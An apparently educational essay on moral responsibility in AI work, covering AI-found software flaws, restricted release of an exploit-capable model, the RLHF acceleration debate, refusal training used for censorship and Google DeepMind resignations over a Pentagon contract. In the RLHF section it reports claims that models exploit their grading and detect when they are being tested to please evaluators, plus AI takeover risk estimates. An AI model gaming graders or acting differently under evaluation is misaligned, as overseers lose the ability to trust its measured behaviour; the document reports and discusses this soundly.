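The number of software flaws recorded worldwide in 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* that the security company VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the 2026 flaws with the help of AI. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the share attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent, or 1,363 flaws so far.

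A steady share can sound reassuring, but each exploited flaw is a way into somebody's computers, and a steady share of a larger total means more of them:

exploited flaws = share exploited × recorded flaws

If attackers use 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, they use 700 out of 50,000 and 1,400 out of 100,000. The number of exploited flaws can rise even while their share falls. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that exploited flaws rose by 10 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while recorded flaws rose by 45 per cent. Defenders also have less time, as the median gap between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days.

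These figures don't show that AI caused the extra attacks. Garrity of VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws found with AI and could confirm that attackers had exploited only 14 (1.3 per cent). Attackers may take months or years to exploit a flaw, so that number could grow. The number of recorded flaws is also a poor measure of danger, because a flaw exists before anyone records it and recording it is often the first step towards fixing it. According to Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks these counts, the number of recorded flaws grew partly because more organisations may now register them, so the site doesn't divide one count by the other.

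On this evidence, coding models have made software flaws much easier to find and have helped some criminals, but attacks have not yet grown as fast as discoveries. People who work on these models can't treat misuse as a remote possibility, though they also have no grounds to assume that most of the flaws the models find will lead to harm.

### Three employees

Imagine three people at a company that makes a coding model. Ruth makes training faster. Martin writes exercises in which the model repairs broken programs. Helen builds a separate tool that only finds exploitable flaws. A criminal gang later uses the company's products to break into a hospital's computers and demands a ransom.

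| | Ruth: faster training | Martin: bug-fixing exercises | Helen: flaw-finding tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Better models will help some attackers | His exercises probably teach the model to recognise flaws | Anyone who has the tool can find ways into software |
| Closeness to misuse | Far, since others decide what to train and who may use it | Nearer, since the skill he teaches is part of the attack | Very near, since the gang needs only an exploit and a target |
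| Control | Over how fast training runs | Over what the exercises contain | Over what the tool reports and, perhaps, to whom |
| Purpose | Cheaper training | Fewer mistakes in software | Depends on whom she builds it for |

Ruth's work improves everything the model does, from translation to chemistry, so she may contribute to more kinds of misuse than the others do. Her share of the responsibility for this attack is still small. She can foresee misuse only in general terms, so she can't tell what precaution to take in her own work, short of not doing it. Her main choices are whether to work for this company and whether to object if it handles its models badly. Her work also makes every ability arrive sooner, which raises separate questions. If Ruth runs the training department and votes on releases, she has much more control and could easily bear more responsibility than Martin.

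Martin knows more than Ruth about this particular danger and can do something about it. He can reward the model for a complete repair and never for a working attack. The model may still learn to attack, as Mythos Preview did without explicit training, but he would avoid adding to that ability directly. He also has good reason to continue, because few of the many flaws found are repaired, and Mierczuk and colleagues' results suggest that models need more practice at what he is teaching. He contributes somewhat more to the attack than Ruth does, but his justification is better, so he isn't much more responsible than she is, as long as he writes the exercises with the danger in mind.

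It rises much more with Helen. The gang had to get several other things out of Martin's model before it was useful to them, whereas her tool gives them a list of ways in. She can't say she was thinking of other uses, because the tool has only one function. She also probably knows who gets it, or could find out.

Such a tool can still be worth building. An ethnic classifier has hardly any good uses, but a program that finds only exploitable flaws could be just what an overworked maintainer wants. Stenberg would presumably have preferred a short list of serious flaws to 19 reports of flaws that weren't there. If Helen's tool searches only code that its user has proved she maintains, and shows the results to nobody else, Helen may do more good than either of her colleagues. If she sells it to anyone who pays, she is like the doctor who sold the prescription, and not caring what customers do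 with it doesn't excuse her. How she controls access to the program could therefore put her at either end of the scale of responsibility.

### Restricting access instead of refusing to build

Helen might say that careful control of access makes refusal unnecessary. Anthropic acted on a similar idea when it limited the release of Mythos Preview. The model's skill at building exploits was one of the main reasons, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. The Decoder reported that only about 50 companies had access in April. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more from such models in the long run, but warn that attackers could have the advantage first if companies release them carelessly. They wanted defenders to secure the most important systems before comparable models became widely available.

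Giving the model only to chosen partners has an advantage over refusing to build it. If Anthropic had never built the model, HAWK's designers would not have learned of the weakness when they did, and the partners would have had fewer fixes to ship. Because Anthropic chooses the users, it can also exclude applicants it has reason to distrust, and it is morally responsible for those it lets in.

But restricted access depends on decisions that people can reverse. Drew Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic reorganised its restricted programmes into three tiers and widened access in October 2026. Admitting more defenders may well have been right. Still, if an employee had agreed to build the model because only a few dozen companies would use it, her reason would have weakened within months, probably without her having any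 say. Martin and Ruth can't fulfil their responsibility by pointing to a policy that someone else controls, but they can ask who may change it before they rely on it.

Restrictions also have to keep working when these capabilities reach general products. According to *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, the company classes finding flaws as dual use and developing exploits as high-risk dual use, and it plans to block most high-risk requests in later models for the general public. Developing exploits has fewer harmless uses than finding flaws, though a defender sometimes needs an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. People who are good at finding flaws may also be good at getting around the block.

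### When anyone can download the same ability

Suppose that nine months after a company restricts its model, another developer releases one with the same ability and open weights, so that anyone can download and run it. The first company's checks still keep the gang from using that company's model, but the gang can now get the same ability from the open one.

What remains is whatever defenders repaired in the meantime. If Anthropic's public register were the whole story, this would be very little. It listed 217 repairs after seven months, or 31 a month. At that rate, the 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers would take

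4,866 ÷ 31 ≈ 157 months

or about 13 years to repair. The true rate is higher, because the register omits the partners' private repairs and some public ones too. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 recorded flaws, about twice the number of repairs in the register. Many of the reported flaws may also be too minor to matter. But even a rate ten times higher would leave more than a year of work, and the open-weight model would arrive before defenders had finished.

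A nine-month head start is much more useful if the company pays people to check reports and write fixes than if it only sends out more findings. A company that restricts access and leaves volunteers to deal with the results limits its own contribution to attacks, but it doesn't use most of the time it gained. In October Anthropic began offering maintainers a scanner they can run on request. This lets them choose when the reports arrive but leaves them more of the checking.

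The company could argue that the open-weight model would have appeared anyway, so refusing would only have deprived defenders of their head start. If that is true, building the model and restricting it was better than refusing. MacAskill allows this kind of defence because the company can point to a benefit and not just to its own replaceability. But the company would need evidence that the other developer didn't depend on the company's example, its published methods or the competition it had created. If the company helped the open-weight model appear sooner, it shortened the head start it claims to have given defenders.

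If the company dropped its own checks because the open-weight model seemed to make them pointless, it would have to justify becoming another supplier to the gang. It would be a more convenient supplier, since the gang would not need computers powerful enough to run the model. The company would also lose the chance to refuse suspicious requests.

The downloaded model changes Helen's position less than she might hope. If it finds everything her tool finds, giving the tool to criminals would help them only a little, but the care she took earlier still counts in her favour. When she agreed to build the tool, she had to judge it by the effects she could expect over its whole life, including after others caught up. A restriction she expected to matter for nine months could justify her work if she had good reason to think defenders would use those months well, but not if she expected the tool's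 main effect to come afterwards.

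## Training from human feedback and research that brings a capability forward

Ruth, the employee who makes training faster, causes everything her company's model can do, including whatever criminals do with it, to arrive earlier than it otherwise would have. This is called acceleration. Researchers can cause it even when they are trying to make AI safer. The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers worried about the dangers of AI developed it, and companies then used it to turn language models into popular products.

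### How the training works

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score and adjusts itself to score better next time. This suits a game with points. But it is hard to write a score for cleaning a table, and a system with a rough substitute may score well without doing what people wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used people's judgements to produce the score:

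1. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which clip a person would prefer.
3. The system practises by trial and error, using the reward model's predictions as its score.

The reward model gives each clip a number. If clip A gets r_A and clip B gets r_B, then

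probability that a person prefers A = e^(r_A) ÷ (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Equal numbers give 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. The gap between two chess players' ratings similarly predicts who will win.

Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human feedback to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious scoring rule. They presented the method as a step towards systems whose objectives match what people want. They also wrote that solving this problem could "increase the reach of machine learning more broadly", so they expected from the start that it would make AI more useful. They acknowledged that two papers from 2012 and 2014 had used the same basic approach on simpler tasks.

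### InstructGPT

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to predict the next word of text from the internet, not to do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's answers to train a reward model.

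The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The extra training was also cheap. Measured in the same units of computing, it took 4.9 for imitation and 60 for reinforcement learning, while GPT-3 had taken 3,640:

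(4.9 + 60) ÷ 3,640 ≈ 1.8 per cent

Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had produced it. Most of the test questions came from OpenAI's customers, so the comparison was close to a test of the product the company was selling.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that making models better at following instructions also makes them "easier to misuse". InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25 per cent less toxic text than GPT-3, but when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. A model that does as it is told is useful for writing propaganda as well as for writing to a landlord. Developers can use the same method to train a model to refuse some instructions, which Ouyang and colleagues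 planned to explore next.

### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano, who had led this research at OpenAI, left in 2021. On 25 January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a defence of the work.

He thinks researchers needed a basic method before they could make progress on harder problems, such as what to do when people can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in how such training might fail. Several more ambitious safety proposals also build on RLHF.

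In a footnote he added later, Christiano said he would "wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who most accelerated AI, but not the top 10. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent during that time and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days.

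Christiano thought others would have developed RLHF anyway. It mattered little to companies' profits at first, and he expected that they would have developed it themselves as it came to matter more. He believed John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and Schulman already specialised in reinforcement learning and wanted to make useful products. Christiano also thought that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF. He wrote that if nobody had adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would have been that cruder methods were good enough.

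He doubted that holding back would have gained much time anyway. People would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

### What his critics replied

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, thought Christiano had greatly underestimated the effect. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, and said ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and added about $10 billion to investment in AI. He also did not believe that others were about to do the same work. Apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, he knew of no other leading company that had set up RLHF. He said a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but the gap was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

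Christiano answered that ChatGPT impressed people mainly because it was easy to use and they hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He guessed that its release brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which implies at least 4 to 8 weeks from RLHF itself. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without RLHF.

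Habryka soon offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, as new evidence. It had become notorious for hostile replies, and another commenter had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, the alternatives to RLHF were perhaps not good enough to sell. But someone else replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF didn't. One chatbot isn't enough to settle the question, especially since outsiders could only guess how it was trained.

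Another critic, in the comments on the same post, argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did no good either. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main effect of most science. This is a good answer, but it means he must also count the harm that came sooner. He also conceded that most of the research meant to build on RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3 and succeeded only with later models. He had expected it to work with models about a hundred times smaller than the ones it needed. Researchers could therefore have waited, which removes part of the benefit he claimed for starting early.

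### His warnings in November 2026

Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and his host, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called RLHF a temporary band-aid because it rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping people. Models are learning to exploit the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also said systems can notice when people are testing them and adjust to what the evaluator wants.

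In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the risk that AI systems take control from humans within a year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He expects better graders to help for only a few more generations of models. He wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "they should stop that right now".

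This is consistent with his 2023 defence. He had said that speeding up progress by a week did little harm in 2018 because few people were then working to reduce the risks. Losing a week matters much more if dangerous systems may be a year away and many people are trying to prepare for them.

### Responsibility for timing

If research brings a capability forward by a period d, and people misuse it at a rate r, then

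harm moved forward = r × d

Suppose people misuse a capability 200 times a month, and a researcher's work makes it available three months early:

200 × 3 = 600 incidents

At any later date while the misuse continues, there will have been 600 more incidents than if the capability had arrived on time. Whether the final total is higher depends on how the misuse ends. If a new law stops it on a fixed date, the researcher has added 600 incidents. But if defenders always need two years from the release to stop it, there will be 24 × 200 = 4,800 incidents either way, and her work only makes them happen sooner. She still bears some responsibility, because the victims may be different people, but less than if she had added 600 incidents.

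The older chemist told George that someone else would do the work. The value of d depends on when that person would have finished, and it is zero only if they would have finished just as soon. Christiano estimates d at a few days, while Habryka's figures imply four to eight weeks. If these estimates applied to this capability, four days would bring forward about 27 incidents, and four to eight weeks would bring forward between about 190 and 370.

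Benefits move forward too. If the capability also prevents b incidents a month, then

net harm moved forward = (r − b) × d

If b is 500, the researcher's three months bring 600 incidents forward but prevent 1,500, for a net reduction of 900. In this simple version, d changes the size of the effect but not whether it is good or bad. As with the transcription program, a good total may justify the research, but the researcher still contributed to the harm.

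The rate of misuse may also grow. Suppose it is 200 in the first month after release and rises by 10 each month as more criminals learn to use the capability. Two years after the date on which it would otherwise have appeared, people have been misusing it for 27 months instead of 24. The difference is what happens in months 25 to 27:

440 + 450 + 460 = 1,350 incidents

But the growth might not depend on the release. If misuse rises each month because more potential victims go online, the early release adds the incidents from the three months before the planned date, which would be 170, 180 and 190, or 540 in total. An estimate of the harm from an early release therefore depends on what makes misuse grow.

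An early release can also do lasting damage by leaving people less time to prepare. If losing three months of preparation raises incidents from 200 to 210 a month for the next five years, that adds 10 × 60 = 600 incidents, as many as in the first calculation. But seeing a capability early can also prompt people to prepare, as Christiano argued about ChatGPT. Habryka worried that a race between Google and Microsoft would make regulation harder, while another commenter thought the same shock might lead the public to demand regulation.

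Christiano's claim that losing a week in 2018 did little harm depends on the same issue. If people prepare in response to what AI can already do, bringing AI forward by a week also brings their preparations forward, and the world loses only a quiet week from 2018. But some preparations, such as passing laws, may take a fixed time whatever AI can do. In that case, the week is lost just before dangerous systems arrive, when more time to prepare would be most useful.

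### Matuschak's reading software

Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher who designs software for reading and learning, asked in his working notes, *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?* (2023), whether his own inventions would speed up AI too much. He described his worry as "a pace issue". He wants very capable AI to exist, but to arrive more slowly or more carefully.

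Matuschak (2023), in *Ethics of AI-based invention*, considers a reading program that would use a language model. A friend told him that he was "just not that important", because AI was moving so fast that nobody would notice any acceleration he caused. Matuschak accepts this about his direct effect. But young designers follow his example, start-ups copy his prototypes, and successful copies attract investors who care little about the ethics of AI. His estimate of d should therefore include what other people do because of him.

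He also asks what would happen if everyone followed the rule that AI inventions are fine in low-risk areas like reading. He thinks jobs might disappear very quickly, whereas an invention that spreads over a generation gives some people time to retire and others time to choose a different career. For this reason, he would not work on self-driving cars until displaced drivers have better support, even though delay means more deaths on the roads. He says he doesn't like this conclusion.

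Matuschak decided that the reading program was acceptable for now. He committed to publishing AI-based work only when he expects it to have significant social benefit, and to avoiding hype when he publishes. Most researchers have fewer imitators than he does, so their indirect effects are probably smaller. But playing down what a system can do takes little effort, and it reduces acceleration without requiring them to give up the work. Matuschak also doubts that safety research is exempt from these questions. He cites RLHF, which was meant to align models with people's wishes but "also unlocked much more capable models".

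### Safety methods in the hands of a censor

Safety research can also be misused directly. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods developers use to stop a model explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it discussing a massacre. These methods work the same way whoever chooses what the model refuses. ICML, a machine learning conference, gave the paper an award. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, praised it for challenging some researchers' "comfortable assumption" that they are a force for good.

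Ball and Hackemann describe three stages at which someone can control what a model tells people:

| Stage | What a censor can do | How lasting it is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Remove unwanted text from the training data | The model never learns the information | Chinese companies filter data with lists of forbidden keywords |
| After initial training | Pick raters who share an ideology, or write rules for the model to follow | Persists, though people can get round it or train it away | China's regulator reportedly wants a set of 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse |
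| During use | Add hidden instructions, or block answers as they appear | Easy to change or remove | Elon Musk's chatbot Grok promoted his political views, apparently after changes to its instructions |

About half of the Chinese refusal questions concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. RLHF belongs to the middle stage. Ouyang and colleagues had already acknowledged that they were training InstructGPT to match the preferences of particular people, mainly their contractors and themselves. A government can choose whose preferences a model is trained to match. Teaching models to refuse was meant to stop users who wanted to do harm, but it also gives more power to whoever decides what counts as harm.

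Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that governments could simply ban models they dislike, as China has done. The option of a ban limits how much safety researchers contribute to censorship, but a ban also deprives a country of a useful tool. With refusal training, a government can have a chatbot that writes good code and won't discuss Tiananmen Square. That contribution is substantial, and it is hard to avoid because the same training keeps the chatbot from helping terrorists.

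They don't want alignment research to stop, since badly aligned models have already been linked to suicides and the danger grows as AI acts more independently. They ask for tests that would reveal, without the developer's cooperation, what a model withholds, and for competition between models so that people can choose a different one. They also want researchers to think harder about misuse in their papers. ICML's guidelines let authors use a stock sentence if the societal effects of their work are well established.

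### Whether a good purpose lowers the blame

Neither a safety researcher nor someone who studies RLHF only because the mathematics is interesting shares a censor's aims. The safety researcher's good purpose lowers her blame further only if it helps justify her work, as it did for the aid agencies in the Rwandan camps. That justification is only as good as her grounds for believing that the work will help. Christiano accepts this, writing that RLHF research isn't automatically good for safety and needs an argument that it addresses important failures.

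A good purpose gives a researcher a greater duty to foresee the effects of her work. A safety researcher defends her project by predicting what it will do, so she can't say that its other effects were too hard to think about. Colleagues may also examine the project less closely because it is called safety research, so she has to do more of the checking herself.

A researcher who justifies bringing a capability forward by its benefits for safety should also test that claim, for instance by asking how soon a company would need the method anyway and whether the safety research that depends on it is ready to begin. It may seem unfair to expect more of her because she cares about the consequences. But a colleague who knows as much and doesn't care must still think about misuse, and he is in a worse position because he can't offer her justification.

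Christiano and colleagues foresaw in 2017 that their method would make machine learning more widely useful. Christiano was wrong about when the later research would work, but he had thought about the question and deserves little blame for the mistake. Censorship by chatbot would have been much harder to predict from clips of a robot doing backflips. It is easy to predict now, and someone who improves refusal training can do something specific about it, such as publishing a test for political questions that a model has learned to avoid.

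## Google DeepMind staff and the Pentagon contract

Alex Turner did safety research at Google DeepMind, which builds Google's general-purpose Gemini models. In early 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to supply such models for classified work, which can include planning missions and choosing targets. Turner spent months trying to stop Google from accepting the Pentagon's terms, and he left after Google accepted them. Others who left that year included a co-leader of the Gemini project and an engineer who had worked on electricity grids.

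### From a pledge to a contract

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the sale agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology, according to its co-founder Demis Hassabis, whom Turner quotes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. In 2018 DeepMind publicly pledged not to take part in or support making, selling or using lethal autonomous weapons, which can pick and attack targets without a human decision. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, also signed the pledge personally.

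Google was then working on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it and several resigned, as Beatrice Nolan (2026) recalls in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons meant mainly to injure people and for surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote an announcement of new principles that left out both limits.

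A Pentagon memo of 9 January 2026 gave AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use", according to Turner's longer essay from that July, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI announced a deal on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts.

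On 27 April, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) described a letter in which employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that over 600 people signed it, including more than 20 directors and vice-presidents. By 28 April, the press was reporting that Google had signed a classified contract.

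AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reports that DeepMind staff in Britain asked the company on 5 May to recognise two unions, in a campaign to stop the US and Israeli militaries using Google's AI. Turner left on 9 June. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android phones, resigned over the contract around the same time. Dean left in August, and two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October.

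Anthropic's dispute is still in the courts. Hegseth had designated the company under two laws, and the rulings so far conflict. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, writing that invoking national security "is not a blank check" to punish critics (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear that case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse argued that the full court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

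### What Google agreed to

The terms became known through The Information, a technology news site that cited a person familiar with the deal. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) summarises them:

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- Both parties agree that the AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons unless people properly supervise and control it.
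- Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that the limits on surveillance and weapons do not place the Pentagon under any enforceable obligation. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract did seem to guarantee that the military would not use its models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, but warned that parts he hadn't seen might undermine this. OpenAI also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

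Restricting the Pentagon to lawful uses also does not rule out what the experts Nolan consulted consider mass surveillance in practice. American authorities can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and have an AI system combine it into profiles.

### Whether there is a wrong to share in

Nobody at Google is complicit unless the Pentagon uses Gemini to do something wrong. In Lepora and Goodin's formula, a legitimate use has a badness factor of zero, so even a large contribution to it adds no blame. Many people think defence work for a democracy is legitimate, and some consider it admirable.

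Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supporting national security, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The company told Reuters that supplying its commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible approach. The Pentagon has said it doesn't want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or develop weapons that operate without human involvement, but wants to be free to use AI for anything lawful.

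After an earlier ruling against Anthropic, acting attorney general Todd Blanche argued that command of the military belongs to the president and his department, not a technology company (quoted in heise's *Anthropic vs. Pentagon*). Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the September decision, took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing an operation to fail.

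The argument about who should decide is a serious one, because voters can replace a president but have no say in who runs Google. If every supplier set its own limits, company executives would be making military policy. But a government's right to decide what its forces do doesn't entitle it to everyone's help. Someone can accept that an elected government may fight a war and still refuse to work on its weapons, as conscientious objectors do. The argument is also weaker for staff outside the United States. Liguori is an Italian who lives in London, and the contract's wording on surveillance covers only domestic surveillance.

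An act can also be lawful but wrong. Turner reminded colleagues that the Pentagon had said its strikes on boats off Venezuela were legal. By then the strikes had killed more than 150 people, and he believed most of them were probably innocent fishermen.

The people who left had different objections. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for a contract that would have allowed military uses such as missile defence but ruled out targeting without human control and profiling people who were not under suspicion. Liguori told The Intercept that she didn't want to work for a company that was going to help kill people (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Better terms might have satisfied Turner, but they probably wouldn't have satisfied her.

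Turner's objection is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on rejecting defence work. Someone who expects the military to behave well most of the time can still expect a contract for every lawful purpose to cover some things she would condemn.

Google could also argue that it was under pressure, since the government had just shown what it might do to a company that refused. Anthropic says its designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Such pressure would reduce Google's blame somewhat, but Google was far less constrained than the bank teller at gunpoint, since it was much richer than Anthropic, which did refuse. Turner adds that even a company forced to sign could have lobbied Congress for legal limits.

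### What each person contributed

| | Work at Google | Response | Likely contribution to military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist and co-leader of Gemini | Signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in March, left in August | Large, since he helped to direct the model the Pentagon would use |
| Alex Turner | AI safety research | Campaigned inside the company, left in June | Indirect, through making models more dependable |
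| Andreas Kirsch | AI research | Criticised the contract in April, resigned in October | Depends on how much his research improved Gemini |
| Sofia Liguori | Started on AI for routing electricity | Stopped working after the contract became public, resigned in October | Very small, unless her methods went into Gemini |

Dean's contribution is the clearest. He knew who the customer was and helped lead work on the product, so there are grounds to ask him to justify his role, whether or not he shared the Pentagon's purposes.

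Safety researchers are in a more awkward position, because making a model reliably do what its user wants can make it more valuable to an army. Their research can also teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but the contract requires Google to help adjust its safety filters when asked. The military could therefore get the reliability without all of the refusals.

Turner also worries about monitoring. Developers can look for signs of deception by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but he expects that a secure military data centre would not, by default, have staff trained to do this. This could be a reason for a safety researcher to stay and help the military learn how, if Google and the Pentagon allowed it.

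Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 and began working on systems to route power through the grid more efficiently. On Kagan's view, her leaving would have almost no expected effect on how the Pentagon uses Gemini. Lepora and Goodin would also give her a very low contribution factor, perhaps zero. Kutz's view is less favourable to her if everything Google does counts as one collective project, because she intentionally did her part of it. But it seems more natural to treat the electricity work and the military contract as separate projects at the same company, since otherwise a cook in a Google canteen would also be taking part in the contract.

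Liguori, who didn't claim to have built a weapon, told the BBC that the company's military work made her "ashamed to work at Google", in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Like George, she can have a good reason to leave even if her work would have added almost nothing to the harm. In her resignation letter, she also rejected the hope that had brought her to Google, which was to use AI to cut waste and clean up electricity grids. She wrote that this belonged to "a fantasy world", given the general-purpose AI that companies were racing to build.

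Kirsch told Business Insider in April that he felt "incredibly ashamed", according to Ground News' *A Google Researcher Says He's 'Ashamed'*. When he resigned, he said that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified settings, or for developing superintelligence safely. His objection could apply to someone whose own research never reached the Pentagon, because it concerns whether the company can be trusted with what its staff build.

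For all four, as for Redmon, leaving could affect only future work. Whatever they had already added to Google's models stayed there.

### A hundred engineers or one executive

Turner thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned. AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace, so he first hoped to organise about ten of them, then decided he might need only Dean. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act, and Turner had lunch with him on 17 March.

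He had a further reason to rely on one person. If ten people agreed to resign together, Pichai wouldn't have to persuade them all to stay. He could offer a few of them large bonuses, and the rest would lose confidence. Suppose each person would hold firm with probability q, independently of the others. Then

chance that all n hold firm = qⁿ

With q at 0.8, ten people all hold firm only about 11 per cent of the time, while one person does so 80 per cent of the time. But a plan that relies on one person fails if that person declines. Turner doesn't reveal what Dean told him at lunch, but he infers from the contract that Dean never threatened to leave.

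Nobody has tested whether a threat from Dean would have worked. Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about 5 per cent of its market value on the news that Hassabis was handing over the daily running of DeepMind. Dean's departure became public at about the same time. This suggests that investors value such people highly, but it doesn't show that Pichai would have given up the contract to keep one of them.

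The best evidence against Turner's low opinion of ordinary resignations is Project Maven, where a petition and a handful of resignations were enough to persuade Google not to renew the contract. But several things had changed by 2026. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. Google could also point to competitors that had already signed with the Pentagon. And a current DeepMind employee told the BBC that people starting their careers could replace those who leave.

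Still, the 2018 protests may have had effects that nobody could have measured at the time. The New York Times reported in March 2026, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven. They also worried that Google researchers, including Dean, had signed the brief supporting Anthropic. Pressure from ordinary staff had made Google look like an unreliable supplier to these officials eight years later. Turner judges a resignation by whether it stops the contract at issue, which leaves out this kind of effect.

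He concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his terms and that Elon Musk's company xAI would have supplied its models anyway. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with seven companies, according to AFP, or eight, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). If Google had refused, the military would have lost one of several suppliers.

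Turner replies that Google could have walked away, and that it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown its independence earlier. That is speculative, but Google's defence supports part of it. Google called its terms standard for the industry, and they became standard only because companies kept accepting them. Each company that signs makes it easier for the next to say that refusing would change nothing.

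### Agreeing not to know

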